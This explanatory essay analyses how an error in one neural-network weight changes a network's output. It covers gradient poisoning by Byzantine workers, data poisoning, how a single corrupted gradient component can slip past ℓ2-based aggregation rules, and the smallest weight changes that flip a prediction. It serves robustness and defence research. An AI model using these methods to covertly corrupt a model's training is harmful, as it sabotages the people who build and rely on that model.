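# How much an error in one neural-network weight can change the output, and what that implies for defences against poisoning

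## What is the question, and what must a reader know to follow it?

An artificial neural network uses a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs are right. Anyone who can interfere with training, by slipping in false examples or false corrections, can leave some of the weights with wrong values. Researchers call this poisoning. How much harm it does depends partly on how much the network's output changes when a weight is wrong.

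*When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) proved bounds on how much an error in one weight can change a network's output. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) connected this effect with poisoning in two questions at the end of the paper. Given such bounds, "can we compute the impact of a poisoning attack" that corrupts just one entry of the gradient, the list of numbers used to update the weights during training? And could the link then reveal "the theoretical limits of any defense against poisoning"? The second question is far more ambitious, because a limit on any defence must also hold for defences that nobody has invented yet.

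### Whole machines and single weights

The question is easiest to understand through distributed computing, where engineers begin by deciding what counts as the unit of failure. El Mhamdi and colleagues described two choices. In the coarse-grained view, the unit is a whole machine that holds a copy of the model and sends bad gradients, and robustness depends on how well the system combines what its machines send. In the fine-grained view, the network is a distributed system, and the unit is one neuron or one weight. The fine-grained view is older in neural-network research. El Mhamdi and colleagues recount that engineers in the early 1990s developed an early form of dropout, which switches off random units during training, to make networks tolerate faults. Others rediscovered it about twenty years later as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data.

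In their own attack, the attacker corrupts a single component of the gradient, which is a fine-grained act, and leaves the whole system with a bad model, which is a coarse-grained failure. They therefore argued that poisoning needs to be studied from both the fine-grained and coarse-grained views.

*Robust Distributed Learning* (El Mhamdi, 2020), a doctoral thesis supervised by Guerraoui, treats the two views in separate parts. According to its abstract, the first and larger part covers the failure of whole learners, with data poisoning as one of the causes. The second part proves upper bounds on the error that spreads through a network when neurons or connections fail, with applications to neuromorphic hardware (chips that imitate nerve cells) and biological networks. The abstract mentions poisoning only in the first part and describes no result that connects the two.

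### A network small enough to work out by hand

A simple example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that chooses between two classes, A and B. One layer of two units (neurons), h₁ and h₂, lies between the inputs and the class scores. Each unit multiplies each input by the weight on the connection from that input, adds the products and passes the sum through an activation function. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, max(0, s), which leaves a positive sum s unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

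```
h₁ = max(0, 0.5·x₁ + w·x₂)      with w = 0.5
h₂ = max(0, 1·x₁ − 0.25·x₂)
score A = 1·h₁ + 1·h₂
score B = 0.5·h₁ + 1.5·h₂
```

For the input (1, 2), the units give 1.5 and 0.5. Class A scores 2.0 and class B scores 1.5, so the network picks A. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) defines the margin as the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. If A is correct, the margin here is 0.5. A negative margin means the network's answer is wrong.

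Now suppose w is 0.4 when it should be 0.5. The one-weight error δ is the weight's actual value minus its correct value, here −0.1. Because x₂ is 2, the sum inside h₁ falls by 0.2, and so does score A. For this input, with the other weights fixed, score A changes by at most twice the size of δ, so 2 is a sensitivity factor S for w. Forward error propagation is the growth or shrinkage of an error as it passes from the faulty weight through later layers. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui treat a dead connection as a weight of zero, which here means δ = −0.5. Both scores are then 1.0, so the margin is zero.

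The "never more than" limit depends on the activation function's Lipschitz constant, K, the largest ratio between a change in the function's output and the change in its input. K is 1 for max(0, s), so an error cannot grow inside the unit, though it can disappear if the sum s is negative. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui give K = 1/4 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve.

A whole network can have a Lipschitz constant too, but the constant depends on whether the input or the weights are changing. Much of the work on robustness keeps the weights fixed and alters the photograph. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) relates the margin to the size of a harmless change in the input in that setting. Evans and Tanner instead alter the weights while the photograph stays the same, and their constant L_θ measures how strongly the output responds. A network's constant for changes to the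 input does not by itself give its constant for changes to the weights.

### One step of training, honest and poisoned

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Here the loss is half the squared difference between score A and a target of 3, which keeps the arithmetic short, though real classifiers mostly use other formulas. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. This network has eight weights, so d = 8 and the gradient has eight components. The smaller of the two networks in the 2018 experiments, which recognised handwritten digits, had about 80,000 weights.

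For w the gradient component is (2 − 3) × 1 × 2 = −2. Gradient descent moves each weight against its component:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient component

Here η is the learning rate, or step size. With η = 0.1, w goes from 0.5 to 0.7. The method is called *stochastic* gradient descent when each step uses a small random sample of the training data, which makes the gradient quick to compute and somewhat noisy.

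Suppose an attacker changes that one component from −2 to 3 and leaves the other seven alone. Then w goes to 0.2.

| | Before the step | After an honest step | After the poisoned step |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Score A | 2.0 | 3.35 | 2.2 |
| Score B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Margin | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.2 |

The push of 5 in the gradient caused an error of −0.5 in the weight, which is the push times the learning rate, with the sign reversed. The network still picks A, but with less than a quarter of the margin it would have had without the push. A push of more than about 6.5 would have changed the answer. The sensitivity factor S has also risen to 2.3, since a weight error of 0.5 now puts score A off by 1.15. S rose because the same step raised the weight from h₁ to A, and the error passes through that weight.

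### Who can send a false gradient?

Large models train on many machines at once. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes an arrangement in which a central parameter server sends the current weights to n workers. Each worker computes a gradient from its own data, and the server combines the n gradients into one update using an aggregation rule, usually the average. Up to f of the workers may be Byzantine, which means that they may send any gradient at all.

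Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine worker can force the average to equal any vector. If nine honest workers report −2 for the weight w and the tenth reports 48, the average is 3, the poisoned value above. Researchers have since designed many aggregation rules that resist such contributions. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) surveys these rules and proves new guarantees for one of them. In the 2018 model, the attacker can see everything in the system, including the honest gradients, but can act only by submitting gradients through the f workers it controls.

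Data poisoning gives an attacker less freedom, because the attacker can only supply false training examples, which an honest computation then turns into gradients. Bareilles and colleagues treat both kinds of attack as ways of manipulating the update to the model. El Mhamdi, in slides on the thesis work, counts any source of gradients as a "worker", even a single social media account. So the Byzantine model is also useful when one company trains one model on data from strangers.

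The two attacks differ in which gradients they can produce. In the small network, a training example has three numbers (two inputs and a target), while the gradient has eight components. A single false example that pushes w at all must also push the weight from h₁ to A, since both pushes require h₁ to be active. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) make the same point in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* about the small colour images in the CIFAR-10 collection. Each image has 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the number of weights in a typical deep network.

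Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that limiting an attacker to false data, rather than arbitrary gradients, hardly protects a model in one setting. The setting is personalised learning with convex losses, meaning losses on which training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best one. If a gradient attack that converges can steer the shared model to some target, false data can steer it as close to that target as the attacker wants. Bouaziz and colleagues tested neural networks, whose losses are not convex, by searching for images whose gradients imitated malicious ones. In the most striking case, poisoning 1% of the points reduced a classifier to random guessing. Their attacker knew the current weights and could prepare new poison at every step, which most data poisoners cannot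 do, but the imitation was still generally weaker than the gradient attack it copied. A bound on the damage from arbitrary gradients is therefore safe to apply to poisoned data under the same conditions, but it may be too pessimistic.

### How far apart are two gradients?

An aggregation rule that rejects suspicious gradients needs a way to measure the distance between them. The ℓ1 norm sums the absolute differences between corresponding components. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute difference.

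The choice of norm matters because, in high dimensions, the ℓ2 distance can hide a large error in one component. Suppose a model has 10,000 weights and two honest gradients differ by 0.01 in every component, as noisy estimates might. Their ℓ2 distance is 1. A poisoned gradient that matches an honest one except in one component, where it is off by 1, is also at an ℓ2 distance of 1, although the error in that component is a hundred times the usual disagreement. The ℓ1 distances do differ, at 100 and 1, as do the ℓ∞ distances, at 0.01 and 1. The attacker's leeway is how far they can push one component away from honest values without having the gradient rejected. El Mhamdi and colleagues built their attack on this leeway and proposed an aggregation rule called Bulyan to reduce it.

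### From a false gradient to a wrong output

A complete answer to the first half of the 2018 question has to trace the error through three stages. An error in the gradient causes an error in a weight, later training changes that error, and whatever remains causes an error in the output. For plain gradient descent, the first stage is the multiplication by η shown above, applied to however much of the false gradient gets past the aggregation rule.

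The effect of the error is harder to calculate once training continues. If the honest and poisoned versions of the small network each take one more honest step on the same example, the error in w shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.24, because the poisoned network's output is below its target and the next gradient step raises w again. But five other weights that were identical in the two versions now differ, including the weight from x₂ to h₂, which is also off by about 0.24. A sensitivity factor for w alone can therefore no longer account for the difference in the output.

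This example happens to pull the two networks back towards each other, but that isn't guaranteed in a large network with a complicated loss, and an attacker may strike again in every round. It is therefore useful to consider the reachable set, which contains all the weight values that training could end with under any attack the threat model allows. If every one of those values gives the right label for a photograph, no permitted attack can change that label, and a proof of this is called a certificate. Proving a limit on every defence instead requires showing that some attack does harm whatever the defender chooses.

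El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bounds apply only to the last stage. Given a faulty weight, they put an upper limit on the resulting error in the output, whether the fault came from a worn-out chip or an attacker. They cover a network already in use, with no further learning that might repair it, and assume nothing about how it was trained.

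## How far can an error in one weight move the output?

Suppose one weight in a trained network is wrong by δ and every other weight is right. Following the error forward one layer at a time gives a limit on how far the output can move.

### From the faulty weight to the output

The faulty weight, which is off by δ, lies on a connection between two units. The sending unit's output, or activation, y is still correct because the error comes after that unit. The receiving unit multiplies y by the wrong weight, which changes its sum by δy. If its activation function has Lipschitz constant K, its output changes by at most K|δy|.

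Every unit in the next layer receives that change through a single connection. If no weight into the layer is larger than m in absolute value, each unit's sum changes by at most m × K|δy|, and its output by at most K times that. After this layer the errors can add up, because each unit receives an error from every unit in the layer before it. If that layer has N units and their errors all push the sum in the same direction, the sum changes by up to N × m times the error in each. In this model, the output node sums its inputs without applying an activation function.

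For a weight into hidden layer l of a network with L hidden layers, the sensitivity factor is therefore:

```
change in output ≤ S × |δ|

S = |y| × K^(L−l+1) × (N_(l+1) × m_(l+1)) × … × (N_L × m_L) × m_(L+1)
```

N_k is the number of units in layer k, m_k is the largest absolute value of any weight into that layer, and layer L+1 is the output. For a weight that leads directly to the output, S is |y|. A bias, the constant that many networks add to a unit's sum, counts as a weight on a connection from a unit whose value is always 1.

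In the small network of the previous section, the weight w multiplies the input x₂ = 2, K is 1 and the largest weight into the scores is 1.5, so the formula gives S = 3. The correct factor for score A is 2, because the weight from h₁ to A is 1. The formula gives a valid upper bound, but it overestimates the factor for A because it uses the largest weight in the layer instead of the one the error passes through.

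### Two layers, then ten

In a larger example, the network has two hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units each, so K = 1/4. The largest weight between the layers is 0.2, the largest weight into the output is 0.1, and the faulty first-layer weight multiplies an input of 1.

| Stage | Largest possible error, as a multiple of δ |
|---|---|
| Sum in the faulty weight's unit | 1 |
| Output of that unit | 0.25 |
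| Sum in each second-layer unit | 0.05 |
| Output of each second-layer unit | 0.0125 |
| Output of the network | 0.125 |

S is 0.125, so a weight error of 0.4 moves the output by at most 0.05. Large errors have a tighter limit because the sigmoid saturates (flattens at both ends). Its output always lies between 0 and 1, so the first unit cannot be wrong by more than 1, whatever δ is. An error of 1 in that unit changes the network's output by at most 0.2 × 1/4 × 100 × 0.1 = 0.5. This cap is lower than S × |δ| once |δ| exceeds 4.

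Each additional layer multiplies the bound by K × N × m, which is 5 for the sigmoid layers here and 20 for rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose K is 1. With ten ReLU layers of the same width and weights, S for a first-layer weight is 0.1 × 20⁹, or about 5 × 10¹⁰. By this bound, an error of one billionth in the weight could move the output by about 50, and a ReLU's output has no upper limit that would cap the change. With ten sigmoid layers, S is about 49,000, but saturation limits the change in output to at most 10, since each of the last 100 units can change by at most 1 and its outgoing weight is at most 0.1.

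Adding layers can also reduce the bound. If the largest weight between the sigmoid layers were 0.02, each additional layer would halve the bound.

### The theorems of 2017

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui used this kind of reasoning to ask how many parts of a network can fail before its output becomes unacceptable. They assumed that the network matches a target function to within ε′ and that its user can tolerate a larger error, ε. The difference, ε − ε′, is how much error failures can add.

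They considered two kinds of faulty unit. A crashed unit sends nothing, which the other units treat as zero. A Byzantine unit may send any value. Their Lemma 1 says that if there is no limit on that value, no network can tolerate even one Byzantine unit. The proof takes a single line: a faulty unit in the last hidden layer sends a number large enough to swamp everything the other units contribute. (This requires its outgoing weight to be non-zero.)

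To get any positive result, they therefore had to assume that a connection can carry only values up to some size C. They justified this limit with work in biophysics and neuroscience on how much signal a nerve connection can transmit. Software has no such limit unless the activation function or the programmer imposes one.

Theorem 1 covers crashes in a network with one hidden layer. The network tolerates any set of crashed units whose number is at most (ε − ε′)/m, where m is the largest weight into the output. With 0.05 of room and a largest weight of 0.01, any five units can crash. Theorem 2 extends the argument to many layers and to Byzantine units. If f_l units fail in layer l, the output error is at most a quantity that El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call the forward error propagation, Fep:

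```
Fep = C × sum over layers l of
      f_l × K^(L−l) × m_(L+1) × product over later hidden layers k of (N_k − f_k) × m_k
```

By Theorem 3, the network tolerates that pattern of failures if Fep is smaller than ε − ε′. Fep can be calculated from just the shape of the network, its largest weights, K and C. Testing this tolerance by experiment would mean trying every combination of failed units on every possible input.

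In the proof, C limits the size of the value that a faulty unit sends, but the error that spreads through the network is the difference between that value and the correct one. If correct values lie between 0 and 1 and faulty values can lie anywhere between −C and C, the error can be as large as C + 1. The formula holds if C limits the error itself, which we assume here.

Theorem 4 deals with faulty connections, the case closest to poisoning. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui treat the fault as an error in the signal that reaches the receiving unit. For a wrong weight, this error equals δ × y, and the theorem assumes that it is at most C. The statement of Lemma 2, on which the theorem depends, places the resulting error at the sending unit, but its proof calculates the error at the receiving unit. Theorem 4 also contains an extra factor, the largest weight into the faulty connection's own layer. This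 factor does not belong there because the error enters after that multiplication, and it makes the limit too small when it is below 1. Deriving S directly, as above, avoids both problems.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui describe all these bounds as tight. Their proofs show that the worst case can occur if the faulty units have the largest weights, their errors all push in the same direction, and the network is already wrong by the full ε′ in that direction on the given input. Nobody could therefore lower the bounds without knowing more about the network, but a particular trained network may never come close to them.

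In the 100-unit example, S reaches 0.125 only if all the weights along the way have their maximum size and matching signs, and every unit the error passes through is at the steepest point of its sigmoid, where its sum is zero. Suppose all the weights between the layers are +0.2, the first-layer units output 0.5 each, and there are no biases. Each second-layer sum is then 10, where the sigmoid's slope is only about 0.000045. A small error δ in the first-layer weight now moves the output by about 0.00002 times δ, less than 1/5,000 of the bound. The matching signs that let errors add up also saturate the second-layer units, and only suitable biases could bring their sums back towards zero.

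### Using the actual weights

The simplest improvement is to use all of each layer's weights instead of only the largest. The absolute values of a layer's weights form a matrix, with one row for each receiving unit and one column for each sending unit. When these matrices are multiplied together, each entry of the result corresponds to a pair of units. To get that entry, we multiply the absolute weights along each path between the two units, then add up the products for all the paths. The entry for the faulty weight's unit and the chosen output, times |y| and the powers of K, is a valid S. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues proved the inequality for errors that start at the input in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (2019), and the same argument works from any later unit.

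In the small network this gives 2 for score A and 1 for score B, both exactly right. It takes about as much computation as running the network once, but it requires knowing every weight after the faulty one. It also ignores cancellation. If the second-layer units in the 100-unit example are identical except that fifty have output weights of +0.1 and fifty have −0.1, their errors cancel completely, but the absolute-value bound is still 0.125.

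Engineers use the same method to control rounding errors. *Spec2Weights* (2026) computes an error limit for each unit in a ReLU network, layer by layer. At each layer, it multiplies the list of limits by the absolute-value matrix and adds a small allowance for new rounding. If the exact output clears the decision threshold by more than the final limit, rounded arithmetic must give the same decision. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) also tracks rounding errors component by component. With a single wrong weight, new error enters at only one unit, and the multiplications at later layers carry its limit forward.

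*Spec2Weights* also takes advantage of inactive units. If a unit's sum plus its error limit is at or below zero, the unit outputs exactly zero with or without the error. A bound for one particular input can therefore leave that unit out, but a bound that holds for every input must include it, because another input may activate it.

### Summarising each layer by a norm

A matrix norm reduces a whole layer to one number, the most by which the layer can enlarge an error of a given kind. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, used norms to bound the difference between the scores of two classes, which is often more useful than a bound on one score. In their setting every weight in one layer may be wrong by up to ε. The activation functions must never be negative, never decrease and have K no larger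 than 1. ReLU and the sigmoid both qualify. The score difference then changes by at most:

```
ε × (sum of the absolute activations entering the faulty layer)
  × (largest row sum of absolute weights, for each layer in between)
  × (sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' output weights)
```

In the small network, the inputs 1 and 2 add up to 3, and there is no other layer between the hidden units and the output. The output weights of A and B differ by 0.5 at each hidden unit, for a total of 1. The bound is therefore 3ε. Small errors can reach it by lowering h₁ and raising h₂ by 3ε each. For deeper networks, Tsai and colleagues give conditions under which the worst case occurs, such as equal row sums in the intermediate layers.

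When the final layer is faulty, their limit is 2ε times the sum of the activations entering it, because one class's weights can fall while another's rise. For errors in several layers at once, they add up the layers' contributions, calculating each from activations that earlier errors may already have enlarged. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), by the same four researchers, allows the input to change as well. In its tests on handwritten digits, networks trained to withstand altered images were still vulnerable to altered weights, in some cases more so than ordinary networks.

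Row sums suit errors that begin in every unit of a layer, but they give a needlessly loose bound for a single wrong weight, because they allow for equally large errors in all the units when only one is wrong at first. In the 100-unit example, this makes the bound 12.5 instead of 0.125. Column sums limit the *total* error across a layer, which starts out as the error in one unit. Using them with the largest output weight at the end brings the bound back to 0.125. A column sum is never more than N × m, so this bound is never looser than the basic formula.

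The spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can multiply a vector's straight-line length, can give a much tighter bound in deep networks with weights of both signs. A 100 × 100 matrix filled with +0.2 has a spectral norm of 20. If the signs are random, the norm is only about 4, because most of the contributions cancel. El-Mhamdi and colleagues nevertheless call products of the layers' norms pessimistic in their 2019 paper. Multiplying the norms assumes that the error reaching each layer points in the direction that layer stretches most, but it usually points in some other direction.

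### The exact value for a small error

For a very small δ there is no need for a bound, because calculus gives the answer:

```
change in output ≈ δ × y × b

b = (slope of the receiving unit's activation function)
    × (sum over the next layer's units of connecting weight × that unit's own b)
```

Here b is the back-propagated signal, the rate at which the output changes as the receiving unit's sum changes. For a unit in the last hidden layer, b is the unit's weight to the output times the slope of its activation function. Training already calculates these signals to obtain the gradient, and a single backward pass gives y × b for every weight in the network. The calculation uses the true signs and slopes, but it needs all the weights and activations, and the result describes only one input and one setting of the weights.

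These methods can give enormously different results. The table shows their results for the ten-layer ReLU network, with weights of magnitude 0.2 between the layers and 0.1 at the output, all with random signs. The first-order value is a rough estimate of its typical size, assuming that half the units in each layer are active and that the faulty weight's own unit is one of them.

| Method | Information it needs | Factor for a first-layer weight |
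|---|---|---|
| Largest weights and widths | Two numbers per layer | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Absolute-value matrices | Every later weight | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Row sums | One number per layer | 5 × 10¹² |
| Spectral norms | One number per layer | about 3 × 10⁵ |
| First-order value | All weights, and the activations for one input | about 2 |

The last row gives an estimate, not a guarantee, because slopes change and units switch on or off as δ grows. When only one weight varies in a ReLU network, the output is piecewise linear in that weight, so the first-order value is exact until some unit switches. For example, when the small network receives the input (−2, 1), the sum inside h₁ is −0.5, so the unit outputs zero and the first-order value for w is also zero. Raising w by 1 makes the sum 0.5, which activates the unit and raises score A by 0.5.

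The first-order value becomes a guaranteed bound only if it is calculated by multiplying |δ| by the steepest slope anywhere between the correct weight and the faulty one. The worst-case formulas don't require a search for that slope because they use the maximum slope at every unit. The same trade-off between search effort and a tight bound applies to finding the smallest weight change that flips a prediction.

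In 2019, El-Mhamdi and colleagues used a first-order calculation to estimate the effect of random unit crashes, and gave an example where it fails. Suppose the output is (x − α)², where x is the value of a unit and currently equals α. The slope is zero, so the calculation predicts no change, but if the unit crashes and x becomes zero, the output rises by α². They proved that the calculation's error is small if crashes are rare, layers are wide and neighbouring units compute similar things. The proof also requires smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU.

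They then trained small sigmoid networks with different amounts of dropout and tested how well each theoretical quantity ranked them by robustness. The first-order estimate of how much the error varies put 3.6% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 24.8% and 31.7% for two quantities based on spectral norms. But the first-order estimate of the average error put 40.8% in the wrong order, not much better than guessing.

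A related measure uses the slope of the loss instead of the slope of the output. *Measurement-driven neural-network training for integrated magnetic tunnel junction arrays* (2023), a study of networks built from magnetic components, defines a weight's sensitivity as the average squared slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Networks trained without regard to hardware defects scored as less sensitive on the defect-free loss than networks trained to allow for defects, because training had made their loss slopes very small. Training is meant to bring these slopes close to zero, but small slopes reveal little about the effect of a large error, so experiments on trained networks are needed to determine how sensitive their weights are in practice.

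### Convolutions, attention and normalisation

The derivation so far assumes that each weight belongs to one connection, but many networks reuse weights. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui note that, of these weights, their bound uses only the largest. However, they consider faults that affect one connection at a time, whereas an error in a stored weight appears at every position where the network uses it. S for a stored weight must therefore add up the contributions from all those positions. Tsai and colleagues write a convolution out as one large matrix, in which each stored weight occurs many times.

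Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also reuse their weights at every position in a text, and they add two components that can further increase the effect of an error. One is self-attention, which sets how much each position draws on the others. It compares a "query" vector from one position with a "key" vector from another by multiplying them. An error δ in one query weight therefore changes the comparison by δ times an activation times a component of the key, which itself depends on activations. As a result, the effect grows faster with activation size than it does in an ordinary layer.

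Self-attention can also amplify an error from an earlier layer, with no fixed limit on the amplification if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. According to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), Kim and colleagues showed that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in that case. For inputs of limited size, there is a bound that grows with the square root of the length of the text. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) explains that limiting the input size is a reasonable assumption because practical transformers have a normalisation step just before self-attention that keeps its inputs within a bounded region.

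Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their spread, so when the values are almost equal, it divides by nearly zero and magnifies any error. Programmers usually prevent this by adding a small constant to the variance. Layer normalisation then has a finite Lipschitz constant, which limits how much it can magnify an error. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) gives a loose bound on this limit.

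*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves the result most directly relevant to weight errors. If the added constant is positive and the weights stay within a bounded range, the whole transformer has a finite L_θ that holds for every input, however long. An error in one weight is a special case, so L_θ is a valid S for each weight the theorem covers. The theorem does not cover the embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each symbol and its position.

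The theorem shows that L_θ exists but gives no useful value for it. The same paper bounds the magnification from normalisation by 1 + 1/√c per layer, where c is the added constant. With the common choice of c = 0.00001, the bound is about 317 per layer, or 10³⁰ over twelve layers. If c is zero, there is no uniform bound. Kövér and colleagues still show that the magnification is probably moderate after a random change to the weights, but that result does not cover changes chosen by an attacker.

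In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) calculated upper bounds on how much a trained transformer's output can change per unit of change in its input. Such bounds also matter for errors in weights, because an error in one layer changes the input to the layers after it. They rescaled self-attention, removed layer normalisation and limited the size of the weight matrices throughout training. For a model with 145 million weights that matched the accuracy of an ordinary one, the bound was 10²⁶⁴.

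In practice, the model came nowhere near that extreme. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues also trained a version with a bound below 10, but its accuracy on internet text was 21%, compared with 39% for the ordinary model.

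## How small a change in the weights can flip a prediction?

If an error δ in one weight changes the margin between the two highest scores by at most S × |δ|, where S is the sensitivity factor, then making those scores tie takes an error of at least the margin divided by S. In the small network the margin is 0.5. Lowering w by some amount reduces score A by twice that amount and score B by that amount, so the margin shrinks by as much as w does. The scores therefore tie when w has fallen by 0.5, as they did when the connection died.

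An attacker who can alter many weights has more options. Evans and Tanner worked out the smallest change to a whole layer, measured by its ℓ2 norm, that produces a chosen new output. For a change to a single weight, this norm is |δ|, so the two kinds of attack are easy to compare.

### One weight or many

The comparison is simplest in the final layer, where nothing comes after the weights to distort the change. Each class's score is the sum of the layer's inputs, z, multiplied by that class's weights. An error δ in one weight moves one score by δ times the matching entry of z. The attacker does best with the largest entry, whose size is ‖z‖∞. If γ is the margin, the smallest error that produces a tie is:

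```
one weight:    |δ| = γ / ‖z‖∞
```

With many weights, the attacker should make the largest changes where z is largest. A change of size r to one class's weights moves its score by at most r × ‖z‖2 (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and it reaches that limit when the changes are proportional to z. It also pays to divide the work between two classes, lowering the correct score by γ/2 and raising the runner-up's by γ/2. Each half needs a change of size γ/(2‖z‖2). Two equal changes to separate weights have a combined size √2 times that of either one, so the total is:

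```
many weights:  size = γ / (√2 × ‖z‖2)
```

In the small network, z is (1.5, 0.5). To make the scores for A and B equal, a single weight has to change by 0.333, while a change spread over four weights needs a Euclidean norm of only 0.224. The spread-out change lowers A's weights by 0.15 and 0.05 and raises B's by the same amounts, which brings both scores to 1.75.

The advantage of spreading a change over many weights, rather than altering just one, grows with the width of the layer. ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, has 512 inputs to its final layer. If they all had the same size a, the smallest spread-out change would alter 1,024 weights by γ/(1,024a) each, giving a Euclidean norm of γ/(32a). A single weight would have to change by γ/a, which is 32 times more. Real activations are uneven, and the ratio falls to about 23 if half of them are zero and to little more than 1.4 if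 one dominates. The smallest change is still usually spread over many weights.

The spread-out attack's factor-of-32 advantage depends on measuring changes with the ℓ2 norm. In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, both attacks in the 512-input example have size γ/a, and no spread-out change to the final layer is smaller than the best single-weight change. The advantage therefore matters only against a defence that measures ℓ2 distance, and it doesn't help an attacker who can corrupt just one gradient component.

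### Working backwards from a chosen output

In an earlier layer, the change has to pass through everything that follows. Theorem 3.1 of Evans and Tanner deals with this by starting at the output. The attacker first picks the new scores, then runs the later layers in reverse to find which sums the altered layer must produce. Call the difference between those sums and the present ones Δ. The layer's own inputs, z, stay as they were, because nothing before the layer has changed. The smallest weight change that produces Δ is then:

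```
change in the weight from unit j to unit i = Δ_i × z_j / ‖z‖2²
size of the whole change                   = ‖Δ‖2 / ‖z‖2
```

Any other solution is this one plus a change that has no effect on the given input and only adds to the size. For the same Δ, attacking a layer with larger activations takes a smaller weight change.

The theorem also covers several inputs at once, which matters to an attacker who wants to change one answer and preserve the rest. A matrix of activations then replaces z, and multiplication by its pseudoinverse replaces the division. If no single change meets every requirement exactly, the formula gives the least-squares fit.

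The later layers can be run in reverse only if they are locally invertible, meaning that any output close to the current one can come from sums close to the current ones. ReLU often violates this condition because a unit outputs zero for every negative sum. Pooling, which reduces a patch of an image to its largest or average value, violates it too. Evans and Tanner therefore pick one set of sums that would give the desired output. The resulting weight change works, but a smaller one may exist.

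The formula can also overshoot because it gives the smallest change for one *chosen* output, when many outputs would flip the prediction. In their experiments, Evans and Tanner lowered the correct score and raised the runner-up's by equal amounts. For the small network this means a tie at 1.75, which requires the first layer's sums to go from 1.5 and 0.5 to 0.875 each. A tie at 2.0 requires sums of 1 and 1, which takes a slightly smaller change to the weights.

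| Layer changed | Tie at 1.75, by Theorem 3.1 | Cheapest tie | Cheapest single weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.326 | 0.316 | 0.5 |
| Final | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.333 |

### A bound that needs no reversal

Theorem 4.1 applies to any network with a finite L_θ, and to changes in all its layers at once. Any change Δθ in the weights that flips a correct prediction must satisfy:

```
γ ≤ √2 × L_θ × ‖Δθ‖2
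```

By the definition of L_θ, the list of scores moves by at most L_θ × ‖Δθ‖2 in straight-line distance. The gap between two scores can change by at most √2 times that distance, and it changes by that much when one score falls as much as the other rises. A weight change smaller than γ/(√2 × L_θ) therefore cannot flip the prediction. A larger one might, but the theorem does not show that any does. Theorem 3.1 constructs a change that does flip the prediction. When Theorem 3.1 applies, the smallest change to a layer that flips the prediction lies between the sizes given by the two results.

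In the final layer, L_θ is ‖z‖2 and the bound equals the exact answer above. Evans and Tanner also proved the theorem for other norms. With the ℓ1 norm, the factor √2 becomes 1 and the final layer's constant becomes ‖z‖∞, so the bound is γ/‖z‖∞, the figure for a single weight. Both versions are valid, but the ℓ1 version is better for an error in one weight.

Neither theorem gives the exact threshold for one particular weight deep inside a network. With a fixed input and ReLU units, a program could find this threshold by changing the weight and tracking the gap between the scores, from each point where a unit turns on or off to the next, until the gap closes. A deep network can have a very large number of these points.

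### Testing the theorems

Evans and Tanner tested Theorem 3.1 on a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. Its activation function, LeakyReLU, shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero, so it is always invertible. They calculated the smallest weight change that would flip the prediction for one input, then used ordinary training to search for a flip, one layer at a time, with a penalty on the size of the change.

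| Layer | Theorem 3.1 | Found with a light penalty | Found with a heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 | no flip |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 | no flip |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 | no flip |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406 | 0.112 |

Training could produce any output that flipped the class, but it never did so with a smaller weight change than the formula gave. In the last two layers, the change was within 7% of the formula's. With an even heavier penalty, training produced no flips. Flipping the class took only about a quarter as much change in the last two layers as in the first. But these results are for one input in a tiny network.

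For Theorem 4.1, Evans and Tanner used a ten-layer network, 32 units wide, without activation functions. They changed the label of one training point and retrained either a single layer or the first k layers together. The total change in the weights shrank as more layers were retrained, as expected, because an attacker who can change extra layers can also leave them unchanged. No successful change to a single layer was smaller than the Lipschitz bound, and the two followed the same trend from layer to layer. Evans and Tanner found the exact and Lipschitz results to be of the same order.

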